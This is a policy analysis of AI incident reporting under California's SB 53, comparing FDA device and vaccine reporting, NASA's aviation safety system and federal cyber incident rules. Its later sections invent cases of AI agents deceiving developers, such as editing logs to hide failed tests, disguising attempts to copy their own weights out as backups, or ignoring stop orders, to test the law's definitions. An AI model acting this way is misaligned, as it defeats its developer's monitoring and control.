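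Independent research on a product can depend on figures that only its maker has. Adverse event reports don't show how many times a device was used, so some researchers ask the manufacturer. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of a device for fixing grafts in arteries, relied on the manufacturer's estimate that about 7,000 systems had been used. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* used the manufacturer's sales figures. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, had no count of procedures and cautioned that its percentages could not show which device was riskier.

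For drugs, federal law requires the FDA to screen reports regularly and publish a list of potential signals every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a drug on the list is under evaluation and that the agency has not concluded that it causes the suspected harm. If the evaluation confirms a link, the FDA can require a new label or a risk management plan, or gather more data.

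### Late, missing and vague reports

Reporting rates depend on the event. The CDC estimated that doctors and others reported only about half of the intussusception cases that followed RotaShield. For adverse events in general, The Scientist cites experts who think only about 10% are reported. The gap makes sense, since a doctor is more likely to report a baby's blocked bowel days after a vaccination than a patient's headache.

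Mandatory reporting has its own problems, including late reports. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. Manufacturers met the 30-day deadline for 71% of reports. Another 4.5% missed the deadline but arrived within six months of the manufacturer learning of the event, and 9.1% arrived later than that. Of these late reports, 1,004 were of deaths.

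*Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group's press release on the study, states that manufacturers submitted over 1.2 million reports late. However, its breakdown gives about 600,000 late reports and another 685,000 with missing or invalid dates, which may or may not have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, about 16% were late. The study relied on manufacturers to state honestly when they had learned of an event, and it could not show whether the delays had harmed anyone.

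Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the riskiest class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the least risky class. Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters and further enforcement, arguing that the deadline was feasible because most companies met it. Late reporting can also hide problems with a device. MedTech Dive gives the example of Philips, which recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists later found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a single company that reports late could distort the whole record.

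A report can also contain very little information. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that letting companies summarise would reduce the burden of reporting, and the FDA has for years let some device manufacturers combine several events in one summary report. Alyssa Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, studied all 6,308 summary reports in MAUDE from July 2019 to June 2025, which covered 159,503 events. According to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026), manufacturers filed 55% of these reports late, and 57% of the reports identified no problem with the device or its use. In 423 reports, the manufacturer wrongly entered "1" as the number of events, which hid 11,902 events, about 28 per report.

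Summaries might be harmless for trivial faults, but 91% of these events involved the riskiest class of device. In 2019 the FDA announced the end of one summary programme, citing transparency, but Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, reports that it continued the practice through exemptions it never made public. If California lets developers summarise events, it could at least restrict summaries to minor events of a known kind and publish any exemptions it grants.

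### What device reports reveal about AI

The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, so its reports already include some AI failures. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined the reports on TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi was on the market for about three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and in that time the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

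The jump in reports is worth investigating, but it does not show that the AI made TruDi more dangerous. If surgeons used the system twelve times as much after the update, an unchanged failure rate would produce a similar jump. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it or its AI to any injury. This is a fair account of what such reports can prove, but it is not evidence that the system is safe. Settling the question would require counting operations and examining what the software displayed during each failure.

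AI errors are hard to identify from the problem codes in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports. Manufacturers choose a code when they file a report, but none of the 40 most common codes in reports received between April and August 2026 separates AI errors from other kinds. In those reports, "Computer Software Problem" appears 11,850 times and "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" 156,996 times. An algorithm that misreads a scan could get the same code as a glucose meter with a faulty sensor, and an analyst would have to read the written accounts to tell them apart.

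Recalls are easier to compare, because the FDA knows how many devices it has authorised. Reuters reports that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This evidence is also only suggestive, since companies may find software easier to recall than hardware.

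Testing medical devices before release still misses many problems. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research on high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the previous decade. More than a third later had serious recalls, and the researchers found no major, consistent link between those recalls and the device features they examined, although some types of device and trial carried more risk. This is a further reason to doubt the working group's proposed exemption for developers who test their models thoroughly, because methods for testing AI models are much less mature than those for medical devices.

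### Reports mistaken for proof

VAERS and MAUDE are public, so anyone can count the reports and draw conclusions from them. The Scientist gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of what happens when people see such data without context. The typical mistake is to treat every death reported after a vaccination as a death caused by it. Suppose doctors vaccinate 10 million older people, 1% of whom would die in an ordinary year. About 1,900 of them will die in the week after vaccination even if the vaccine is safe. The more diligently doctors report those deaths, the worse the vaccine will look to someone who only counts reports.

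Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises manufacturers, expects AEMS to make misreadings more common because it publishes reports almost immediately and lets users compare products and draw charts. The firm warns manufacturers to expect questions from plaintiffs' lawyers and advocacy groups. AEMS tells users that reports may be inaccurate and contain unverified claims, but that disclaimer probably does little for someone who sees only a screenshot of a chart.

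Closing the database to the public would have prevented some of this, but it would also have kept outsiders from discovering that manufacturers were reporting late. It would be better to publish the reports along with the results of officials' checks. In the rotavirus case, the CDC gave the number of reports, the number that reviewers confirmed and the number it would have expected by chance, so readers could see why the agency was worried but unsure.

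### What carries over to general-purpose models

Several of the device rules would work for AI with little change. Developers could be required to report harm that their models may have contributed to, without waiting for proof, and malfunctions that would probably cause serious harm if they happened again. The duty to evaluate complaints would also work for AI. The clinic whose assistant doubled the doses would tell the software company, as a hospital tells a pump manufacturer, and the company would have to read the complaint and decide whether to report it.

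Identifying what failed is much harder with AI than with vaccines or medical devices. Patients receive vaccines in measured doses on known dates, and many devices carry a serial number. A person who uses an AI assistant often can't tell which version of the model answered, and the company whose software includes the assistant may have added its own instructions and documents. Reuters could compare reports from before and after TruDi added AI because the AI came in a single announced update. Developers may change a general-purpose model repeatedly, which leaves no single date for such a comparison.

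An AI failure is in one respect easier to investigate than a broken pump. If the developer has kept the version of the model involved and a record of the conversation, its engineers can rerun the conversation on it a thousand times. Models can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer would not rule out a fault, but a thousand attempts would show roughly how often the model makes the mistake.

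Establishing causation is a bigger obstacle. Few AI harms resemble intussusception, a rare and distinctive condition that appeared within days of vaccination. A patient may take a wrong dose the day an assistant recommends it, but someone whose delusions a chatbot encouraged may get worse over months, and for other reasons as well. New York's hospital records gave the CDC a normal rate of the condition for comparison, but many AI harms have no such baseline. If a chatbot has 100 million users, many will suffer a crisis shortly after a conversation, whatever the chatbot wrote.

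Wei and Heim see pesticides as a useful comparison for AI, since they can hurt both the farm workers who spray them and consumers far away. Poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, state governments and several federal agencies all collect or share data about pesticides. AI may need a similar range of sources, but somebody would have to combine the reports and remove duplicates, which the FDA has found difficult even within one agency.

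Unlike drug makers, AI developers can have a record of how their products are used. A drug company knows how many pills it has sold but not who took them or what happened next. A company that runs a model on its own computers can log every conversation, so it can supply the denominator that report counts lack and search for cases that nobody reported, as Kaiser did with its hospital records. After a few reports of doubled doses, a developer might search the logs of two versions of its model that had each answered a million questions about medicines. If it found 20 doubled doses from the old version and 200 from the new one, the error rate would have risen from one in 50,000 to one in 5,000, which a proportional reporting ratio could not establish.

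The developer has to keep such logs and be willing to search them, and users have a privacy interest in what they contain. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no logs when other people run the model on their own machines. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models could publish periodic reports on downloads, queries or users, which would give at least a rough denominator. So far, developers have disclosed little about the effects of their models in use. They scored an average of 15% on this in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the lowest result in any area.

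Even complete logs would show only the model's outputs, not what people did in response. The developer in the example would know that its model had recommended 200 doubled doses, but someone would have to call the clinics to find out whether any patient had taken one.

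## Lessons from aviation and cyber incident reporting

Medical device manufacturers sent the FDA hundreds of thousands of reports after the legal deadline. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots and other workers voluntarily report mistakes that hurt nobody, in return for some protection from punishment. They now file about 100,000 reports a year. Congress has also promised protection to companies that report cyberattacks, but it made those reports compulsory. Both systems are relevant to the working group's suggestion that safe harbours could reduce underreporting by AI developers.

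### Accidents go to one agency and mistakes to another

Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, of any accident and of certain serious incidents. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a reference page for pilots, operators may also have to send follow-up reports until the account is accurate and complete. The Board has no regulatory authority, so it cannot fine airlines. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies are more willing to cooperate for this reason and because the Board lets outside experts take part in investigations.

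The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports of less serious events. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report an unsafe event or a hazardous situation, such as a confusing runway sign that has not yet misled anyone. The FAA and the NTSB deal with accidents, while ASRS looks for their precursors, according to slides by NASA (2016).

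A footnote in the California Report appears to misidentify which agency grants immunity to people who report aviation incidents. In the main text, Bommasani and colleagues correctly describe ASRS as a system that NASA administers for the FAA, but the footnote says that the NTSB's reporting systems "include limited enforcement immunity" to encourage voluntary reports. The FAA states on its website that it grants the immunity itself, and the NTSB has no penalties to waive. The mistake matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because ASRS depends on separating the agency that receives reports of mistakes from the agency that can penalize the people who made them.

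### How ASRS handles a report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was created after a safety warning reached only one airline. In October 1974, United Airlines pilots reported an incident to their employer, but there was no mechanism for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). That December, TWA Flight 514 crashed, an accident that the United incident had foreshadowed. The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975, and NASA and the FAA established ASRS in April 1976.

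NASA is well suited to collecting aviation incident reports because, unlike the FAA, it has no power to suspend a pilot's certificate. NASA (2021) calls itself an "honest-broker", separate from both the employer and the regulator. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on their own work, which is less of a concern with outside agencies.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends to 5,000 feet when the controller had cleared her only to 6,000. The plane lands safely. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens if she reports the mistake:

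1. She fills in a form online or on paper, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report reveals a hazard that others could encounter, the analysts can send an alert to an organisation able to fix it, without revealing who reported it.
4. The analysts combine her report with any others about the same event and decide whether it needs full analysis. They may telephone her with questions.
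5. NASA returns the strip to her as proof that she reported, and removes everything that could identify her from its own records.
6. If the report received full analysis, a coded version enters a public database. NASA destroys the original.

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are confidential, and they become anonymous only once the analysts have finished with them. Until then, NASA has to know who the reporter is because the analysts may need to telephone them.

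The FAA may not use her report to discipline her, but it could learn about the descent in another way, for instance from the controller. It could then still find that she had broken the rules. However, an FAA circular promises that it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she noticed it or should have noticed it.
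- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law in the previous five years.

The waiver does not cover air traffic controllers, who, according to NASA (2017), have a separate programme.

The ten-day deadline gives pilots a reason to report before they know whether anyone else noticed the mistake. The five-year condition makes the waiver hard to abuse. Careless pilots can file as many reports as they like, but the FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty, so they can't count on a second waiver soon afterwards. Pilots who break a rule on purpose or cause an accident get no waiver.

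### What ASRS reports can and cannot show

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, the latest year in its briefing, or about 8,800 a month, up from about 400 a month when the system began. By the end of 2023, it had received more than 2 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 278 reports.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but the remedy is sometimes simple. One alert in 2023 concerned the direction planes should circle while waiting near a radio beacon. The FAA found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart did not match, and expected corrected charts to be ready by 5 October. After another alert, Los Angeles International Airport said that an area of pavement met the standards but that its markings might be hard to see in bad weather. The airport promised to enlarge a painted X there and move it closer to the runway.

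The number of ASRS reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded many planes, so fewer people had anything to report. Like VAERS and MAUDE, ASRS does not count the occasions when nothing went wrong. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a page on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, advises caution about any statistic based only on the number of reports. It also says that airlines' automatic monitoring of flight data is likely to affect how crews use ASRS, since many airlines encourage crews to report to them directly when the data trigger an alert. A change in the count may therefore reflect a change in where crews send their reports.

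The public database also contains only the reports that analysts chose to examine in full, and nobody can ask the pilot further questions once NASA has destroyed the original report. The system is good at finding problems such as a misleading chart, but the FAA can't use it to work out how many pilots the chart has misled.

### Compulsory reports of cyberattacks

After data breaches and ransomware attacks (in which hackers lock a victim's data and demand payment) rose in 2020 and 2021, Congress began to consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, requires critical infrastructure organisations to report serious attacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Act left many details to CISA, which published a proposed rule in April 2024, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure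 Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*.

*CIRCIA* (Jaikaran, 2024), a briefing for Congress, describes a proposed rule on reporting cyber incidents to CISA. The rule would apply to organisations in sectors such as energy, healthcare and finance that are too large to count as small businesses, and to some smaller ones that meet sector-specific criteria. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident, such as one that stops an organisation from doing business or seriously affects the safety of its industrial equipment, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. They would also have to send CISA important new information as they found it, and keep their records of the incident for at least two years.

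In return, the reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws, courts could not admit them as evidence, and nobody could sue a company on the basis of its report. Regulators could not use a report against the company that sent it, but they could act on the same facts if they learned them from a journalist or a whistleblower.

A company that did not report an attack would lose some of this protection. If CISA learned of the attack another way, it could ask the company for information and issue a subpoena if the answer was inadequate. It could then share what it obtained with prosecutors and regulators, and the Department of Justice could sue a company that did not comply. Like the ten-day deadline for pilots, these rules give a company a reason to report before someone else reveals what happened.

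CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*, industry would bear $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. The working group's figure of billions for CISA alone therefore looks too high. The government's share is about $109 million a year, or about $5,700 for each of the 210,525 reports CISA expected over the period. That is nearly a thousand times the roughly $6 per report that the FDA spent on operating its databases.

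The estimate also casts doubt on the working group's claim that companies bear reporting costs only when something goes wrong. Industrial Cyber reports that industry's biggest expense would be learning what the rule requires, followed by keeping records and then reporting. About 316,000 organisations would have to understand and comply with the rule, though the average one would send fewer than one report in 11 years. This would be less of a problem for a law that covers only frontier developers, since few companies would need to learn it.

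CISA has been slow to finish the rule. CIRCIA required a final version within 18 months of the proposal, or by about October 2025. In July 2026, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target of September and said a lapse in government funding had delayed meetings with companies. CISA missed that target too, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on 11 November, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expected the rule to take effect in early 2027. The draft has not been made public, as Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes, so the details may change.

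Part of the delay comes from the number of organisations affected and the rules they already follow. A federal council identified more than 50 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, and many commenters asked CISA to reduce the burden and the overlap. SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it, but it applies to far fewer companies. CIRCIA gives California a model for protecting companies that report. However, no company has had to file a report under CIRCIA in the more than four and a half years since it passed, so there is no evidence yet that the model works.

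### Whether protection would bring in reports about AI

ASRS is the better test of the working group's view that reporting works best when the reporter and the government both want to reduce a risk. Pilots want safe flights as much as the FAA does, since they are on the plane. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Pilots are rarely to blame for hitting a bird, so they need little protection to report it. It seems likely that the shared interest in safety explains much of the reporting in aviation, and that immunity matters mainly when the reporter has made a mistake. But nobody has run ASRS both with and without the waiver, so the two effects are hard to separate.

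The Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA also runs, for the Federal Railroad Administration, was modelled on ASRS but did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Having a trusted agency receive the reports was not enough. A pilot can write to NASA without asking her airline, whereas the rail system depended on companies choosing to join.

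Reporting to an enforcer can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. The laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. A state that mainly wants companies to be more careful may therefore not need to offer them much protection.

A pilot fears losing her certificate, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. An AI developer probably worries more about lawsuits, bad publicity and losing customers to a rival, and a state agency can do little about the last two. Waiving SB 53's maximum fine would save a large frontier developer $1 million, less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Protection from lawsuits, as in CIRCIA, would be worth more to a developer, but it could deprive an injured customer of useful evidence. A state could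 reduce that risk by giving the strongest protection to reports of events that harmed nobody, as aviation does.

Competition is another obstacle. An error in a chart endangers every airline, and reporting it gives none of them an advantage. A developer that reports a flaw in its own model may help its rivals avoid the same flaw or give them a selling point. Partly for this reason, Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would support a voluntary system as the aviation industry has. Labour unions also help the FAA run some of its other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions. If AI companies did cooperate as closely with their regulator as airlines do, they might gain too much influence over it.

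Engineers and testers at AI developers are the closest equivalent to pilots. They see models misbehave, and may keep quiet about their own mistakes for fear of losing their jobs. An independent agency could collect their reports and remove their names, as NASA does. SB 53 protects employees with safety duties who warn of serious dangers or breaches of the law, but it may not protect an engineer who reports that she gave an agent the wrong permissions and caught the error in time. A waiver like the FAA's would not help her much, because any punishment would come from her manager. She would need legal protection from dismissal, and the agency would have to describe the error so that her colleagues could not tell it was hers.

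### Hiding a name among five companies

Removing names protects reporters well when there are many of them. NASA receives about 2,000 reports a week, so a published account of a pilot who descended too far could be about any of thousands of people. Only five Bay Area companies counted as large frontier developers in 2025. Suppose the state published a report that a developer's coding agent had deleted a customer's backups in the week after the agent's release. If only one of the five had released a coding agent that month, anyone who followed the industry would know which company it was. The state could leave out the date and the type of product, but other developers might then be unable to tell whether their own models had the same problem.

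The state would often do better to publish the hazard and leave out the event, as NASA does in its alerts. For example, it could warn that agents with permission to delete old files sometimes treat backups as old files. Developers would know what to test for, and the warning would not identify the developer involved unless the fault was unique to its model. The agency would still know who had filed the report, so it could ask them questions. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory reporting systems for companies do not offer anonymity.

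This would not work for the most serious incidents, which may be unique and may already have been in the news. The state could keep reports of those incidents secret, but it could not promise a developer that nobody would guess who had sent them.

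## What counts as a reportable event

SB 53 makes four kinds of event, which it calls critical safety incidents, reportable. Three of them require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, whereas most of the reports that NASA collects from pilots describe events that hurt nobody. Legislators narrowed the definition in the two months after it first appeared in the bill in July 2025.

### Two earlier approaches

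The California Report does not formally define a reportable event. The closest it comes is an example in its list of benefits, where Bommasani and colleagues suggest covering damaging output, such as events involving "material harms to life, physical property, or financial interests". This wording sets no minimum number of victims, so one person who lost her savings after following a chatbot's advice would count if the loss was "material", a term the report does not define.

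SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, looked at risk instead of harm. It defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which meant, roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The increase in risk had to come from one of four things:

- a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested
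- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of the technical or administrative controls on a model
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm

An event could have been reportable even if it hurt no one. For example, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have had to report the theft if it demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe.

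The California Report's wording includes small harms but could miss a dangerous event that harmed nobody. SB 1047 covered such events but excluded small harms. SB 53 mostly combines the narrower parts of both, since it usually requires actual harm, like the California Report's example, and mainly covers catastrophes, like SB 1047.

### How the definition narrowed

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as of 8 July and the amendments Senator Wiener had agreed to make. The table compares both with the law Newsom signed.

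| Event | Bill on 8 July | Amendments agreed in July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights | Reportable in every case | No change | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Threshold lowered to more than 50 people | More than 50 people or over $1 billion, with fewer routes to the harm |
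| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Minor rewording | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Any case outside a test designed to elicit it | No change | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model reaches a danger threshold for the first time | Not included | Added | Not included |

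Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) described the bill in July as requiring companies to report incidents "such as theft of sensitive technical details", which would include stolen model weights. Under the enacted law, developers have to report stolen weights only if someone is hurt as a result.

Developers would have set the danger thresholds in the last row themselves. The committee cited an April 2025 document in which OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk. Under the July amendments, OpenAI would have had to tell the state when a model first crossed that threshold. A developer could have avoided reporting by setting its thresholds very high. But the rule would also have kept up with the technology to some extent, because each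 threshold a developer added for a new danger would have created a new reportable event.

By 5 September, the bill included the injury requirements and no longer had the threshold rule. In a second analysis, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The listed changes include limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, but the analysis does not name who asked for that limit.

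The sources reveal more about the changes to "catastrophic risk". In July, a coalition of the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups objected to several parts of that definition, and many of its objections match the final text:

- The coalition complained that the bill used three overlapping terms, one of which was "dangerous capability". Legislators folded that term into the definition of catastrophic risk.
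- It said that existing software could already "assist in a cyberattack". The enacted definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.
- It called it contradictory to cover both a "single incident" and a "scheme, or course of conduct". Only "single incident" remains.
- It wanted to exclude publicly available information and cases in which the model's contribution was not material. The law excludes both.
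- It also wanted to exclude theft by deception and cyber threats, but the law still covers some of each.

This is good evidence, though not proof, that the coalition influenced the definition. The injury requirement is harder to trace. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, had complained that companies might face investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". Requiring an injury would address that complaint, but the group was writing about models that evade human control, not about stolen weights.

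The public had little chance to debate the narrower definition. The committee held another hearing on 11 September because the Assembly had amended the bill substantially since July. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, which limited the main testimony to eight minutes. The Assembly passed the bill the next day.

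### What "catastrophic risk" means

Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

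- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes a risk that would otherwise qualify if it comes from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. For example, the risk from a poison gas recipe that a model copied from a library book would not count. If the model had combined a hundred scientific papers into instructions that a beginner could follow, the exclusion probably would not apply, because no library has those instructions in a similar form. A developer cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a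 rival's foundation model gives the same answer.

The exclusion resembles the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Losses in share value do not count as property damage, so they do not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

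Read literally, the word "foreseeable" excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, however many people died. Yet the working group's main argument for reporting was that it can reveal harms nobody predicted. In practice the gap is probably small, because the listed routes are broad and a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen, say, a cyberattack by its own agent. The bigger limitation is that the list of routes is closed. If a model gave thousands of people harmful medical advice, more than 50 could die without any weapon, crime or loss of control.

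### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights if this results in death or bodily injury. The injury may come long after the theft. Suppose hackers copy a model's weights in March, remove its safeguards, and use it in September to sabotage a water treatment plant, making a dozen people ill. The developer does not have to report the theft in March. In September, the developer has to report it only after discovering that the hackers used its model, which may never happen because they ran the model on their own computers and the developer has no logs.

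"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is also reportable, but it is unclear how much harm is required. For example, terrorists might use a model's expert help to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but kill twelve people. On a strict reading, the risk did not materialise, because it was a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. On a looser reading, it materialised when the terrorists released the pathogen, and the twelve deaths are the resulting harm. The legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally, which favours the looser reading. But the strict reading fits what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July, that the high threshold meant the bill captured "only the most dire situations".

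The committee seems to have expected the law to apply earlier than it does. In both analyses, it says that a developer would have to alert law enforcement immediately if, for example, it detected that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. But the law requires that alert only for a critical safety incident. If the weapon has not been used, it has not hurt anyone, so the example does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident unless the model also deceived its developer.

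Loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A single minor injury is enough, a much lower threshold than the one for catastrophic harm. The law does not define "loss of control". An agent that ignored an order to stop and then shut down a hospital's ventilation would presumably qualify if a patient was hurt, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that ignored its developer's rules about medical advice would. Property damage alone no longer makes a loss of control reportable. If an agent escaped its restrictions and destroyed $900 million worth of records without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control, and the damage would be too small to count as catastrophic harm.

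The only kind of incident that never requires an injury is deception by the model itself. The developer must report if all of the following are true:

1. A frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer.
2. It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
4. The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

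Deceiving a customer does not by itself make an incident reportable, even if the customer was the one monitoring the model. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception. A test of hacking skill does not qualify, so a model that deceived its developer during one might still cause a reportable incident, which matters for the Hugging Face breach.

The requirement of increased catastrophic risk leaves the most room for judgement. Suppose an agent writing software for its developer edits a log to hide a failed test. This is deception, but the developer could reasonably say that it does not make an event with more than 50 deaths any more likely. If the agent edited the log to hide an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server, the case for reporting would be much stronger. Most incidents will probably fall between these two, and the developer makes the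 initial decision alone, using evidence nobody else has.

SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident. This definition covers all foundation models, not just frontier models, and includes unauthorised access to weights that results only in damage to or loss of property. The law protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. An engineer whose job is to prevent thefts of weights that would cause only financial loss may therefore be protected, although her employer would not have to report such a theft.

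### Five events under both definitions

The following cases are invented. The middle column applies the California Report's example of material harm to life, physical property or financial interests, and the last column applies SB 53.

| Event | California Report's wording | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a frontier model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Doubtful | No |
| A man stops taking his heart medicine on a chatbot's advice and dies | Yes | Almost certainly not |
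| AI agents with cloned voices trick 300,000 people out of $4,000 each | Yes | Doubtful |
| A benefits agency's model wrongly rejects 20,000 claims, mostly from one ethnic group | Yes | No |
| An agent in a developer's laboratory tries to copy its weights to an outside server, and a firewall stops it | Doubtful | Doubtful |

It is unclear whether the theft of the weights is reportable under the California Report's wording. The theft harms the developer financially, because it loses exclusive control of a valuable asset, but the model has not produced any damaging output. Elsewhere the working group refers to "unintended/detrimental outcomes", which would cover the theft more easily.

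The man's death would be reportable under SB 53 only if the chatbot's advice amounted to a loss of control. Bad advice from a chatbot that is working as designed is not clearly a loss of control.

The fraud's $1.2 billion total exceeds the threshold, and theft by false pretence is one of the listed crimes. But the law also requires the agents to have acted without meaningful human oversight, so the fraud could fall outside the definition if a gang chose the victims and checked the results each day. It is also unclear whether 300,000 thefts are a single incident. If each phone call is a separate incident, the largest loss is $4,000. The July version would have settled this, because it covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident.

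The benefits agency's errors could ruin thousands of people, but the case would not qualify as a catastrophic risk even if the lost payments exceeded $1 billion, because the definition does not cover discrimination.

The attempted escape is the only case that SB 53 may cover more clearly than the California Report's example does. Nobody suffered material harm, but the agent may have deceived its developer. If the agent disguised the copying as a routine backup, and the attempt showed materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would probably have to report it. If the agent did not try to hide the copying, the event would not be reportable, although it might be just as dangerous.

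### Whether the list is too short

The working group advised starting with a short list of reportable events to prevent a flood of trivial reports. The July wording on deception could have caused such a flood because it covered any deception that subverted a developer's controls or monitoring. A company that runs thousands of coding agents might have had to report several edited logs a day. Requiring a link to catastrophic risk removes most of those reports.

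The trade groups also argued that a developer cannot feasibly report incidents in systems it does not control, since other companies modify frontier models and build products with them. This is a reasonable argument for giving those companies a reporting duty, or for limiting the developer's duty to what it knows, but it is not a reason to let a developer leave a theft from its own computers unreported.

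The working group's advice also leaves open how short the list should be. In July, the bill's supporters, including its co-sponsor the Secure AI Project, said it already had "a tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". At the time, that set included every theft of model weights and every loss of control that damaged property.

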